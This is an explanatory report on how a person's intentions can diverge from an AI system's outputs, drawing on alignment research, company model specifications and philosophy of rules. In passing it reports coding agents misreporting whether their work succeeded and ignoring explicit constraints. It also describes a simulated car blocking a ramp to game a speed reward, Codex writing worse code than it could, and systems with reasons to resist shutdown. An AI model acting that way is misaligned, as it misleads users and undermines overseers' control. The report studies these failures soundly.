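# From what a person means to what a model does: when outputs match intentions, and how to tell

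## What has to match what, and where can the match fail?

People direct artificial intelligence (AI) systems by describing what they want. The description may be a sentence typed to a chatbot, a written rule, a score for the system to maximise or a set of labelled examples, and it always leaves something out. The system fills in the rest, and its behaviour may or may not match what the person had in mind. AI safety researchers treat this as part of the alignment problem. Researchers in human-computer interaction study much the same thing in different terms, asking how people tell a machine what to do and check that it did so.

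Norbert Wiener raised this worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), where he compared learning machines with fairy-tale magic that grants wishes literally. In one story he retold, a man wishes for £200 and receives it from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. In Wiener's industrial example, a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity, and its owner may go bankrupt from unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. The owner has not communicated his whole purpose, and he discovers the problem too late to intervene. Where a machine acts too fast for anyone to stop it, Wiener wrote, we had better be sure that we have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

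### One request, followed through

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives a smaller, hypothetical case. A customer tells a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month. Instead, the chatbot pays immediately, using all the money in the current account and triggering overdraft fees the customer cannot pay.

The customer starts with a mental model, an internal picture of how something works. Part of it covers the task, which is to put the rent on the credit card at the end of the month. The other part covers the AI system, and the customer may assume that the chatbot knows about the card and the date. The instruction is whatever the person gives the system to convey the intention, in this case a request to pay the rent. The output is what the system says or does, in this case an immediate payment. The intended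 behaviour is everything the customer wanted, including hidden requirements that the instruction left out, such as not overdrawing the account.

The output matches the instruction because the landlord has the money, but it doesn't match the intended behaviour, which is what matters to the customer.

Three steps lead from an intention to a judgment of whether the output matches it. The person expresses the intention, the system interprets the instruction and fills in whatever it leaves open, and someone compares the output with the intention. These steps follow the cycle of input, execution and assessment that *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) adopts from older work on interfaces. Terry and colleagues point out that in traditional software the user's input selects a specific operation, such as deleting a word, whereas with current AI the user describes an outcome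 and the system chooses the operations. The system therefore now decides much of what the user once decided.

In Sikes and Sreedharan's account, the trouble starts with how the customer expresses the intention. The customer held a false belief about what the chatbot knew, or forgot to mention the card and the date. The chatbot then chose an optimal plan, which in their formalism is the one that reaches the stated goal in the fewest actions. Overdraft fees do not affect that count. The instruction was misspecified, meaning that the system could carry it out correctly, by its own model of the task, and still violate the intention.

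Suppose instead that the customer writes "pay my rent on the 30th with my card" and has both a credit card and a debit card. The chatbot waits until the 30th and charges the debit card, which draws on the same nearly empty account. The request is ambiguous, but if the chatbot has access to a year of statements showing the rent on the credit card every month, a competent bank clerk in its place would have known which card the customer meant. The failure then lies mostly in interpretation. How much to blame the wording and how much the interpretation depends on what information the system had, and the division is often unclear.

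It is blurry in real use too. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands inside a programming project. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. In 26.95% of these episodes, the agent had acted on a misreading of the request. One developer asked for pagination, meaning pages to click through, and got a page that scrolls endlessly. They attributed 44.10% of these misreadings to a gap in the developer's instruction.

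Comparison can fail as well. Suppose the chatbot has paid from the current account and replies, "Your rent is taken care of." The customer reads this as confirmation of the month-end card payment and doesn't notice the mistake until the fees arrive. In 22.58% of Tang and colleagues' episodes, the agent misreported the status of its own work, such as whether it had succeeded, which is information a developer would use for the comparison. People can also see a mismatch where there is none. If the landlord makes the rent due earlier and the chatbot therefore pays early, a customer who missed the notice may complain even though the early payment served their intention well.

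Some outputs are easy to check and others are nearly impossible. A user can usually see whether a generated picture will do. But Terry and colleagues recall that a panel of twelve referees could not certify the machine-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, a theorem about packing spheres, after four years of work. The difficulty of checking also limits the figures from coding sessions, because Tang and colleagues counted a mismatch only when a developer objected in the log. Their percentages leave out problems that developers never noticed or fixed by hand without comment.

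Terry and colleagues attach a kind of alignment to each step: specification alignment (agreeing on what to do), process alignment (agreeing on how to do it) and evaluation alignment (helping the user verify and understand the result). The rent case shows that the person sets the division between "what" and "how". The chatbot treated the choice of account as a detail of execution, but it was a large part of what the customer meant by the request.

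### A finite instruction and an open set of cases

A better request from the customer would have helped, but no wording settles every case, such as what the chatbot should do if the card has expired, the landlord has raised the rent, or a second month's rent is outstanding. The customer could add a clause to settle any one of these, but its words would need interpreting too. Terry and colleagues give the example "Write me a TODO app", which leaves open the programming language, the platform and the features. Jacob Steinhardt (2023), in *Aligning Massive Models*, adds that in open-ended settings it is hard even to list what we care about, and that designers may discover a missing requirement only after deploying the system.

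Generalisation means extending an instruction, or a set of examples, to cases it does not cover. The person has some way of extending "pay my rent" to new circumstances, mostly without having thought about it, and the system has another. The two can agree on every case anyone has tried and differ on the next. Even a thousand past payments labelled "correct" might fit both the rule "use the credit card" and the rule "use whichever account has the most money available", if the two rules happened to give the same answer each time.

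Matching what a person means is much easier when the purpose does not matter, as an early attempt shows. In 1968, according to Xerox's *1983 Interlisp Reference Manual*, Warren Teitelman added a facility called DWIM ("Do What I Mean") to a system for the programming language Lisp. DWIM ran when an expression caused certain kinds of error. If a programmer typed PRETTYPRNT, it searched a list of functions that programmer often used, found PRETTYPRINT, announced the correction and carried on. In "trusting" mode it made most corrections immediately. In "cautious" mode it asked for approval, though for most corrections it went ahead if nobody answered in time. The manual reports that DWIM almost never made a mistaken correction. Its description of the task suggests this was because another Lisp programmer could fix these errors without any information about what the program was for.

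Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* treats the command as a small version of today's alignment problem, because people still give mistaken or ambiguous instructions and want machines to act on what they mean. The aim is the same, but the circumstances differ a good deal. "Pay my rent" contains no error to trigger a correction, and no list of near matches will supply the missing date. A Lisp programmer could also usually undo a bad correction, while a customer may not be able to recall a payment.

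### Some terms from machine learning

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its outputs score better on some measure. At first, the measure is how much probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next in a large body of text. But a likely continuation may not be a useful answer. Steinhardt describes what happened when someone asked GPT-3, an early large model that had been through only this first stage of training, how to steal from a grocery store. It produced more questions of the same sort, as if continuing a list, rather than answering or refusing. Developers therefore train models further, on answers that people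 have written and on people's ratings of the model's answers.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy as a mapping from everything that has happened so far to a probability for each possible next action. A reward function returns a number at every step, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to make these numbers as high as possible over time. A reward function is thus also an instruction, and it can go wrong like any other. Quanta Magazine tells of a programmer who wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture. He rewarded speed and penalised collisions of the front bumper, and the machine started driving backwards. Leike and colleagues say reward functions are hard to write partly because the user understands the objective only implicitly.

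Distribution shift means that a system is used on cases that differ from those it was trained on. A banking chatbot might be trained on customers with comfortable balances, for whom paying immediately from the current account was always right. If it does the same for a customer with almost nothing in the account, the payment causes an overdraft.

The word "prediction" causes confusion in this field because machine-learning papers often use it for a model's output, while a person also predicts what a model will do. In this report, "output" always means what the model produces, and "expectation" means what a person predicts it will do. An expectation is also distinct from an intention, although the two happened to coincide for the rent customer. After one overdraft, a customer may correctly expect the chatbot to pay too early again and still not want it to. An output can also serve an intention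 without being expected. Leike and colleagues cite Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in the program's favour. Nobody expected the move, so a system that only ever met expectations could not have made it.

### Unable, mistaken or disregarding

The same overdraft can have different causes. The chatbot may be unable to do what the customer wanted because it has no access to credit cards. It may have access but misread "my card" as the debit card. Or it may disregard what the customer meant. In that case, it handles the card correctly in other tasks and answers correctly when asked how this customer pays the rent, but still pays from the current account, perhaps because its training rewarded finishing quickly. The bank statement looks the same in each case, but the remedies differ. A clearer instruction may fix a misreading,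 but it does nothing for a chatbot that cannot access the card and may do little for one that already has the information and acts otherwise.

The best-known definition in the area counts only some of the failures in this list as misalignment. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed calling an AI system aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. He has since used the narrower name "intent alignment", for example in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. By this definition, an assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if it believed the person likes apples. Inability and honest misreading are failures of competence or knowledge, and only disregard is misalignment. Leike and colleagues instead require behaviour in accordance with the user's intentions, and by that standard buying the apples is a failure. Neither condition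 implies the other, since a system with the wrong aim can still happen to pay the rent correctly. Christiano's definition picks out the fault that more knowledge would not fix. The behavioural definition is the relevant one for someone who wants to know whether the rent will be paid correctly.

"Trying" is an awkward word to apply to software. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's programming model Codex, replaces it with conditions on what a model can do. A model counts as intent misaligned if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, even though it can output A and can distinguish situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. A model can show that it has a capability indirectly, by solving another task that requires it. The paper presents these conditions for misalignment as sufficient and says that no satisfactory formal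 definition exists yet.

For example, when the code in its prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex tended to write worse code than it was capable of writing, and the gap grew with model size. The model could do better, so inability doesn't explain the gap. Unclear instructions don't seem to explain much of it either, because explicitly asking for correct code helped only a little. A model trained to continue text plausibly will continue buggy code with more buggy code, which fits its training objective but is bad for the programmer.

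A model's inability can also hide a fault in the instruction. Steinhardt describes a traffic simulator in which a learning algorithm controls one car and earns reward for the average speed of all the cars. A small neural network learned to merge smoothly onto the highway, as the designers had hoped. A large enough one learned to park on the on-ramp and block it, because this let the cars already on the highway drive faster and one stationary car barely lowered the average. Both networks had the same reward function, and the smaller one matched the designers' intention only because it failed to find the behaviour that scored higher.

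The causes are harder to separate in data from ordinary use. The most common complaint in Tang and colleagues' sessions, at 38.33% of episodes, was that the agent had violated an explicit constraint, for example by asking for confirmation after the developer had told it not to. Faulty code, the category nearest to inability, appeared in 17.82%. (An episode can carry several labels, so the shares overlap.) An agent may violate a stated constraint because it disregards it or because it has lost track of it over a long session. In some cases the agent misjudged its own abilities, as when one declined to take a screenshot although it had a tool for doing so. The cause labels are also among the least reliable in the study, since two human experts gave the same ones for only 65% of a sample. It is seldom possible to tell from a log of an agent's actions whether it misread or disregarded the request.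 To find out, someone has to vary what the system knows and see whether its behaviour changes.

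## What counts as what a person meant?

The rent customer had one payment in mind, but an AI system built to do "what the customer wants" could still have several different targets. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), by Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, describes six. The system might do what the person instructs, what they intend, what their behaviour reveals that they prefer, what they would want if they were rational and informed, or what is in their interest. It might also do what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it, which involves considering people other than the one giving the instruction.

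### One payment, five targets

In the original example, only the instruction and the intention differ, but a few more facts make the other candidates for what the customer meant differ too. Suppose the customer usually pays the rent on the 4th, having forgotten that it was due at the end of the month. The customer has never noticed that the card company adds a 3% fee to rent payments. The customer also has savings, but is keeping them for a holiday while the card debt grows.

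Paying at once from the current account follows the instruction, but the customer intended to pay by card at the end of the month. Their record also points to the card, but on the 4th because they forget, so a system that learned preferences from behaviour would pay on the 4th too. If the customer had known about the fee, they would have chosen a bank transfer on payday. It may be in their interest to pay from savings and clear the card debt, even if they would still prefer the holiday after hearing all the facts.

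Gabriel finds problems with each of these. Instructions can be taken too literally, which is what ruined King Midas when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. People can intend things that are ill-informed or that harm others. Behaviour shows only how people chose in situations they have faced, so it is little help in an emergency, and people sometimes choose what harms them. Correcting for that means deciding what counts as being well informed or living well, and the customer may disagree with the answer.

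As a system moves from following instructions towards serving interests, it relies more on its own estimate of the customer, and the customer becomes less able to correct it. A customer who sees the overdraft can say "that isn't what I meant", and nobody is better placed to know. They have much less authority about what they would have chosen if they had been better informed. This seems a good reason to treat intention as the default target, though it doesn't follow that every intention is worth carrying out.

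### What two developers ask for

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. It distinguishes helpfulness from "naive instruction-following" and lists what Claude should attend to in a request. Immediate desires are the outcomes the person is asking for, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. Final goals are the motives behind the request. A programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them. Background desiderata are hidden requirements, such as staying in the same programming language, that the person might not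 mention even if asked about their goals.

The last two items on the list are autonomy and wellbeing. If the customer insists on the card despite the fee, Claude can object but should then do as the customer wishes. A person's interests therefore matter in Anthropic's account, but Claude is supposed to weigh them without being paternalistic.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition) does a similar job for the models behind ChatGPT. It tells the model to consider the literal wording of an instruction together with the intent and context behind it. In its example of a misunderstood task, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. The words arguably allow this, but deleting files that the user wanted sorted may destroy years of work, whereas the opposite mistake wastes only a minute.

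OpenAI's advice on underspecified requests takes account of this difference. These requests are clear but lack information the model needs to carry them out as intended. The model should give an answer that works under several readings or make a safe guess, stating its assumptions and asking questions as appropriate. When it acts in the world, it should limit the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. For example, if a user tells it to delete old promotional emails, it should propose archiving them instead.

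OpenAI also limits how far the model may infer what a user wants but hasn't said. The model can advise a user on a difficult situation with a peer, but it must never message the peer on its own initiative. For longer tasks, OpenAI wants the user and the model to agree on a scope, meaning the range of actions an instruction authorises. The model must keep to this scope even when going beyond it seems best for the user.

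The two companies mostly agree on how to read a single request. They disagree more about what should guide a model when its instructions don't cover a situation. Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules, and tries to explain the rules it does impose. It concedes that rules are more predictable and harder to manipulate, and that violations are easier to spot, so it keeps firm rules for cases where errors would be very harmful. It mainly objects that rules fail in situations the people who wrote them didn't foresee. Anthropic hopes that a model that understands the reasons behind a rule could construct the rule itself and see when it doesn't serve its purpose. It also believes that this approach generalises better in training, which is a separate empirical claim.

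OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) defends a longer list of explicit policies. A capable model can often solve a maths problem without detailed rules, but OpenAI argues that intelligence alone does not determine how to trade off competing values. A model also rarely knows the user's full situation. And if the only instruction were "be helpful and safe", people outside the company could not debate where the boundaries should lie, or tell whether a surprising refusal was a mistake or a policy.

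I would not make too much of this contrast, since each company uses some of the other's method. 

Anthropic has a short list of things Claude must never do, and OpenAI says explicit rules won't capture everything important about a model's behaviour. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the move echoes Anthropic's approach. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks the contrast between the two companies has if anything widened, because OpenAI still relies on principles and rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character. He quotes OpenAI as saying that a model that follows instructions only literally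 fails in cases nobody anticipated, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgment for the person's.

OpenAI lets the model raise what a user might want on reflection, but not act as if the user had already decided. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes the model helping someone compare job offers. The model may use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it.

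In a harder case, a user tells the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate lava cake. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that the model should ask about the exception and place the order if the user confirms it. If the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, the model shouldn't ask at all, because the earlier instruction was only about impulse orders. thezvi objects that people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than this. His objection is hard to settle by looking more closely at what the user meant, because the user meant both the earlier instruction and the later request.

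### Preferences that form while choosing

So far the customer has had a definite intention, and the only difficulty was finding it. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed evidence that people often form a preference while answering a question about it. In some of the best-known experiments, from the early 1970s, he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small win and the other with a low chance of a large win. Many people chose the bet they were likelier to win, but when asked to price each bet, they often put a higher price on the one with the larger prize. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this finding in 1979, but found that it persisted when people played for real money.

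A travel-booking system could run into the same problem. It might ask a customer which of two trips they prefer, or how much they would pay for each. Both are sensible ways to find out what the customer wants, but the answers might favour different trips.

*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons why a request may leave a detail open. The user may not need to settle it, as with the reference number on a rent payment. The user may have an answer in mind but not have conveyed it, as with the credit card. Or the user may have no answer yet, but would accept some options and reject others on seeing them, as the rent customer might if the landlord offered a discount for paying three months in advance. Ram and colleagues draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that people commit to an end without settling every detail of how to reach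 it, and fill in the plan as they go.

When the chatbot asks "Do you want the discount?", it therefore draws out an existing answer if the customer has thought about it, and helps to create one if the customer hasn't. In the second case, the wording of the question and the options offered with it may affect what the customer ends up wanting. Ram and colleagues reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems and found that the systems seldom recorded which parts of an intention came from the user and which from the system, and almost never distinguished a tentative preference from a commitment. The review covers creative work such as writing, coding and design, and it classifies how systems treat intentions rather than what users had in mind, so we can't use it to estimate how often users' intentions are unformed.

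The best reply to Slovic is that an unfinished intention still rules out a great deal. People in the betting experiments gave conflicting answers when they had to weigh the chance of winning against the size of the prize, but there is no reason to think they were unsure whether they wanted more money or less. The rent customer may have no view on the discount but still be certain they don't want an overdraft. Many everyday requests involve some preferences this definite, which a system can satisfy or violate.

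For the rest, there is no earlier intention for the output to match. We can instead ask whether the customer accepts the result after seeing the alternatives, and whether the system presented those alternatives fairly. Acceptance alone is weak evidence, because a system could steer people towards whatever is easiest to deliver and still leave them all satisfied.

### What past cases leave open

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that affects even firm intentions. A teacher trains a pupil to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, and the pupil does so correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. The pupil thinks this continues the series in the same way. The teacher didn't mean this, but it is hard to say what makes the pupil's continuation wrong, since the teacher probably never thought about the step after 1000.

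Saul Kripke developed the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57, and now answers 125 when asked for 68 + 57. Kripke defines a function, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All their past calculations fit quus as well as they fit plus, so Kripke asks what fact about this person makes it true that they meant plus. They might say that they had a method in mind, such as counting two heaps together, but their past uses of "count" would also fit some equally strange alternative. They might say that they were always disposed to answer 125. Kripke replies that people are also disposed to make mistakes, and that facts about what someone would answer don't establish what they should answer to be faithful to what they meant.

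The customer's past rent payments also fit more than one rule. Any number of card payments is logically consistent with a switch to the current account next month, even if the customer would be right to complain about it.

Wittgenstein thought that following a rule is a practice, and that people who have learned it can usually go on without first choosing an interpretation. He did not conclude that any continuation is as good as another. One of his examples also helps with hidden requirements. Someone says "show the children a game", the other person teaches them to gamble with dice, and the first says that they didn't mean that sort of game. They can be right about this even if they never thought of dice, so an intention can cover cases that the person has not considered. Accountants agree about sums in spite of Kripke's argument, and since the argument applies to all language, it gives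 no special reason to doubt that instructions to machines have a meaning.

This reply relies on people having similar training and natural reactions, and whether an AI system shares enough of these has to be tested. It also works best for ordinary cases. If the landlord dies and two heirs each demand the rent, the customer may have no inclination to pay one rather than the other, and two sensible people who know the customer well may disagree about what "pay my rent" requires. The customer still has to decide, so reading their mind would not help.

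Long written guidelines also leave some cases unresolved. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 queries in which principles in such guidelines conflict, and found thousands of contradictions or ambiguities. They designed the queries to provoke conflicts, so the number doesn't show how often these problems arise in ordinary use.

### Is it a good target for very capable systems?

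When a chatbot pays a customer's rent, it is hard to object to it doing what the customer meant. People disagree about whether this is still a good target for systems much more capable than the people instructing them. The main alternative is to give a system good values and let it act on them.

The strongest argument for instruction-following is that developers may get a system's values wrong. A system that acts on slightly mistaken values might resist correction, whereas people could tell an instruction-following system to stop. Anthropic accepts a version of this argument even though it wants Claude to have good values. Training is imperfect and could produce a model with harmful values, so for now Anthropic asks Claude to prioritise not undermining human oversight over its broader ethical principles.

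Instruction-following also spares developers from deciding what is good for everybody. OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is its own goal, and that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. If models obeyed only the instructions that OpenAI considered good for society, the company would be making moral judgments on a very broad scale. People could also instruct a capable system to describe the likely results of a major request before carrying it out, which should catch some misunderstandings. Some supporters see instruction-following as a temporary arrangement, in which controllable systems help people work out what values later systems should have.

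But a system that follows instructions can do harm if the people instructing it are foolish or malicious, and a more capable system would do more damage. This was part of Gabriel's objection to intentions as a target. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic proposes unlimited obedience. OpenAI has rules that no user can override, and Anthropic wants Claude to feel free to refuse as a conscientious objector, even when Anthropic makes the request.

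Such a system also might not let people stop it. If its overriding aim is to finish the current task, it has a reason to prevent new instructions that could interfere. Developers could instead make it care most about following the next instruction, but then it has a reason to avoid being shut down, since no instructions could reach it afterwards. They might avoid both problems by ranking its priorities: shutting down on request first, openness to new instructions second, and the current task third. This ranking is easy to write down, but nobody knows whether training could make it hold in a system far more capable than today's.

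*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi's commentary on an earlier edition of the Spec, agrees that a model has to follow the spirit of its rules for the arrangement to work, but warns that doing so could have bad consequences in a sufficiently capable system under enough logical pressure. He compares this to Isaac Asimov's fiction, where robots reason their way from simple laws about protecting people to managing the future of humanity. A very capable model might avoid the literal reader's mistake of ignoring an instruction's purpose, yet conclude that the purpose justifies almost anything.

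The two philosophical challenges make this worse. If someone tells a very capable system to cure a disease, they will never have imagined most of its options and will have no preferences about them. The system can ask, but the person may be unable to evaluate the plans and may form their preferences from the system's descriptions. "Do what I meant" then gives much less guidance than it does in the rent example, and the result depends more on the system's own judgment, even though instruction-following was supposed to reduce that dependence.

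Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a system with subtly wrong values is more dangerous than a person with bad instructions, and about how long people will be able to check what they are approving. OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to accept being stopped, but they differ more over instructions to act. In the 2025 edition of its Spec, OpenAI told its models to refuse a request only when the written order of authority required it, whereas Anthropic leaves Claude some room to refuse a request because Claude judges it to be wrong.

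## Why can an instruction go wrong when its author would still call it right?

The rent customer's request can go wrong even if they know exactly what they want and the chatbot carries out instructions faithfully. Suppose they wrongly believe that the chatbot charges the credit card by default and waits for the due date. "Pay my rent" would be a complete instruction for a chatbot that worked that way, so rereading it may not reveal the fault. To find it, they would have to learn something about how the chatbot actually works.

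In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) built a formal theory around this kind of mistake. They argue that research on AI objectives had concentrated on how hard reward functions are to write, and had overlooked the more basic difficulty that everything a person tells a system depends on what that person believes about the system. To show that a simpler way of stating objectives would not remove this difficulty, they studied plain goals instead of reward functions, in a world where the result of every action is certain.

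### Any plan that would do the wrong thing

In one example, someone asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The nearest leaves are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard, so the shortest plan uses them. The person wanted good tea, but either forgot to say so or never considered that the robot might use anything else.

In this setting, a state is a list of the facts that are true at some moment, and an action makes some facts true and others false. A goal is a list of facts that must be true at the end. G is the goal the person states (there is a cup of tea), and G′ is everything they want (there is a cup of tea, and it contains good leaves). G is misaligned if any sequence of actions, starting from the robot's real situation and using its real abilities, ends in a state where all of G is true but some of G′ is not.

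The word "any" makes this a very strict test. Suppose someone moves the good leaves to the front of the cupboard, so that the shortest plan uses them and the robot makes the tea the person wanted. The goal is still misaligned, because the robot could have fetched the poor leaves instead. The test is even harder to pass when the person has unspoken prohibitions. If the customer asks for the rent to be paid but doesn't mention that they also want no overdraft, a plan that pays by card and then overdraws the current account for no reason still reaches the stated goal. To pass the test, an instruction would have to list every requirement except those the robot couldn't violate.

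### What the person checks, and in which world

*Handling Reward Misspecification in the Presence of Expectation Mismatch* (Sreedharan and Mechergui, 2024) extended the theory to reward functions and called the result "expectation alignment". In this model, a person chooses an instruction by imagining how the robot would behave under a candidate reward function. They accept the function if the imagined behaviour brings about the outcomes they want.

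A domain is everything about the task except the reward: the possible states, the available actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, the starting state, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Dᴿ is the domain the robot actually acts in, and Dᴴ is the domain the person believes it acts in.

The expectation set, Eᴴ, describes what the person wants as limits on how often the robot visits certain states. Each element has the form ⟨S, O, k⟩, where S is a set of states, O is a relation such as "=" or ">", and k is a number between 0 and 1. "Never enter the flower bed" becomes ⟨{flower bed}, =, 0⟩, and "get to the front door at some point" becomes ⟨{front door}, >, 0⟩. A state's frequency is roughly the share of time the robot spends there, with early visits counting for more. Sreedharan and Mechergui assume only that such lists can represent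 what people want, not that people carry them in their heads. The set contains intended behaviour, which in this theory is also what the person expects, since they pick a reward that they believe will produce it.

Three definitions follow.

- A reward function is human-sufficient if every policy that the person thinks the robot might adopt under it satisfies all of Eᴴ in Dᴴ.
- A human-sufficient reward function is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal for it in Dᴿ violates some element of Eᴴ there.
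- A policy is expectation-aligned if it satisfies all of Eᴴ in Dᴿ.

By these definitions, a misspecified reward is always one that its author would accept. Sreedharan and Mechergui exclude typing errors and bugs in the reward code. The mistakes they do cover can arise when the person is wrong about what the robot can do, how the world responds to it, or which policy it will find. The person may also predict the policy correctly but misjudge its results, for instance by overlooking an unlikely route into a forbidden state.

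This test is much looser than the one for goals, because only optimal policies count. With the good leaves at the front of the cupboard and a small penalty for each action, the request for tea now passes. The appropriate test depends on the system. If a planner reliably finds an optimal policy, the other policies it could have followed don't matter. A language model can't be relied on to find one, so there is some reason to worry about bad plans that a perfect planner would never choose. Sikes and Sreedharan keep the strict definition in their 2026 tests on language models. However, almost every ordinary request fails that definition, so it can't separate dangerous requests from merely brief ones.

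### Two switches

The clearest case of a false belief in this theory involves a robot and two switches. Switch 1 takes the robot to an unsafe end state, and switch 2 takes it to a safe one. The person wants the robot to reach the safe state and never the unsafe one, but believes that switch 1 leads to the safe state and switch 2 to the unsafe one.

Sreedharan and Mechergui attach rewards to taking an action in a state, and the end states allow no further action, so only two numbers matter: r₁, the reward for pressing switch 1, and r₂, the reward for pressing switch 2. The person will accept a reward function only if r₁ is greater than r₂. If the two were equal, either switch would be optimal, and the person would foresee the robot sometimes pressing the one they think is dangerous. In the real domain, every reward function with r₁ greater than r₂ leads the robot to the unsafe state. One with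 r₂ greater than r₁ would work, but the person would reject it. Choosing the numbers more carefully wouldn't help, because the person has already chosen correctly for the robot they imagine.

In Theorem 1, Sreedharan and Mechergui claim that for some pairs of domains Dᴴ and Dᴿ and some expectation set Eᴴ, every human-sufficient reward function is misspecified. They only sketch a proof, but an existence claim needs just one example, and the switches provide it.

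The example depends on where the rewards attach. If the person could reward the robot for being in the safe state, and give nothing for pressing either switch, that reward would look right to them and also work in reality. This matters because Sreedharan and Mechergui attach rewards only to states in their own experiments. They also sketch a case in which the robot may visit either of two acceptable states, but one of them makes it slip into a forbidden state, and the person is wrong about which. With rewards on states, a heavy penalty for the forbidden state solves that problem too, both in the domain the person imagines and in the real one.

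The theorem still holds for rewards on states, but showing this requires a different example. Suppose a caretaker wants a robot to inspect both a store room and a yard, and can only reward it for each time step it spends in one place or the other. The robot can enter either place first. The caretaker believes that a robot that enters the store room will move on to the yard at the next step and stay there, while one that enters the yard will just stay. If the caretaker is right, the two routes differ only in the first step, so the caretaker must set a higher reward for the store room than for the yard to make the robot visit both.

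The building is actually laid out the other way round. A robot that enters the yard goes on into the store room, which is the dead end. The routes again differ only in the first step, and the robot goes straight to the store room because the reward there is higher, so it never inspects the yard. This happens with every reward the caretaker would accept.

Even this problem can be solved by letting the state include a record of where the robot has been. Sreedharan and Mechergui mention such records as a way to express an order of visits. A reward for having visited both places is right in both the building the caretaker imagines and the real one. The theorem therefore shows that a reward function that can refer only to certain things, such as single actions or single rooms, may be unable to express an intention in a way that works in both the world the person imagines and the real one. It doesn't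 show that false beliefs make a good reward function impossible, or how often this failure happens.

Ordinary instructions can also depend on a false belief. A customer might say "Pay from the account ending in 42" believing that this is the credit card. If they have misremembered the number, a chatbot that follows the instruction will use the wrong account. "Pay by credit card" would avoid that error. Naming the outcome rather than the means protects against some false beliefs, but it lets the system choose more of the means, which leaves more room for side effects the customer didn't think to exclude.

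### Treating the stated reward as evidence

If people write a reward for one environment and the system runs in another, the system could treat the stated reward as evidence of what they want rather than as the objective itself. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly while preferring dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on maps of dirt and grass. Her reward has no penalty for lava, which she never considered, so when the robot encounters lava, it may drive straight through.

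Their main assumption is that Alice is likely to choose a reward to the extent that it leads to good behaviour, by her real standards, in the environment she had in mind. Suppose a reward function is a list of weights, one for each feature of the terrain. Let v be the weights Alice wrote down and w a guess at the weights she really wants. Let φ(v) be the average amount of each feature that the robot encounters if it optimises v in Alice's training environment. Then

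P(v | w) ∝ exp(β · w·φ(v)),

where w·φ(v) is the score that Alice's real weights would give to this behaviour, and β expresses how good she is at choosing rewards. Bayes's rule reverses the inference, giving the probability of each w after seeing v.

The training maps contain no lava, so the amount of lava in φ(v) is zero, and the guessed weight on lava makes no difference to the formula. A weight of −100 explains Alice's choice as well as a weight of 0. Her silence about lava is therefore no evidence that she doesn't mind it. But her preference for dirt over grass is evidence of what she wants, because it changed how the robot behaved on maps she had considered.

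To act on this uncertainty, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot draws a sample of plausible weights and chooses the route that does best when the least favourable weights in the sample apply. It therefore treats a square that might be terrible as bad, even if the square might also be harmless. If it averaged over all the guesses instead, it would again be following a single set of weights.

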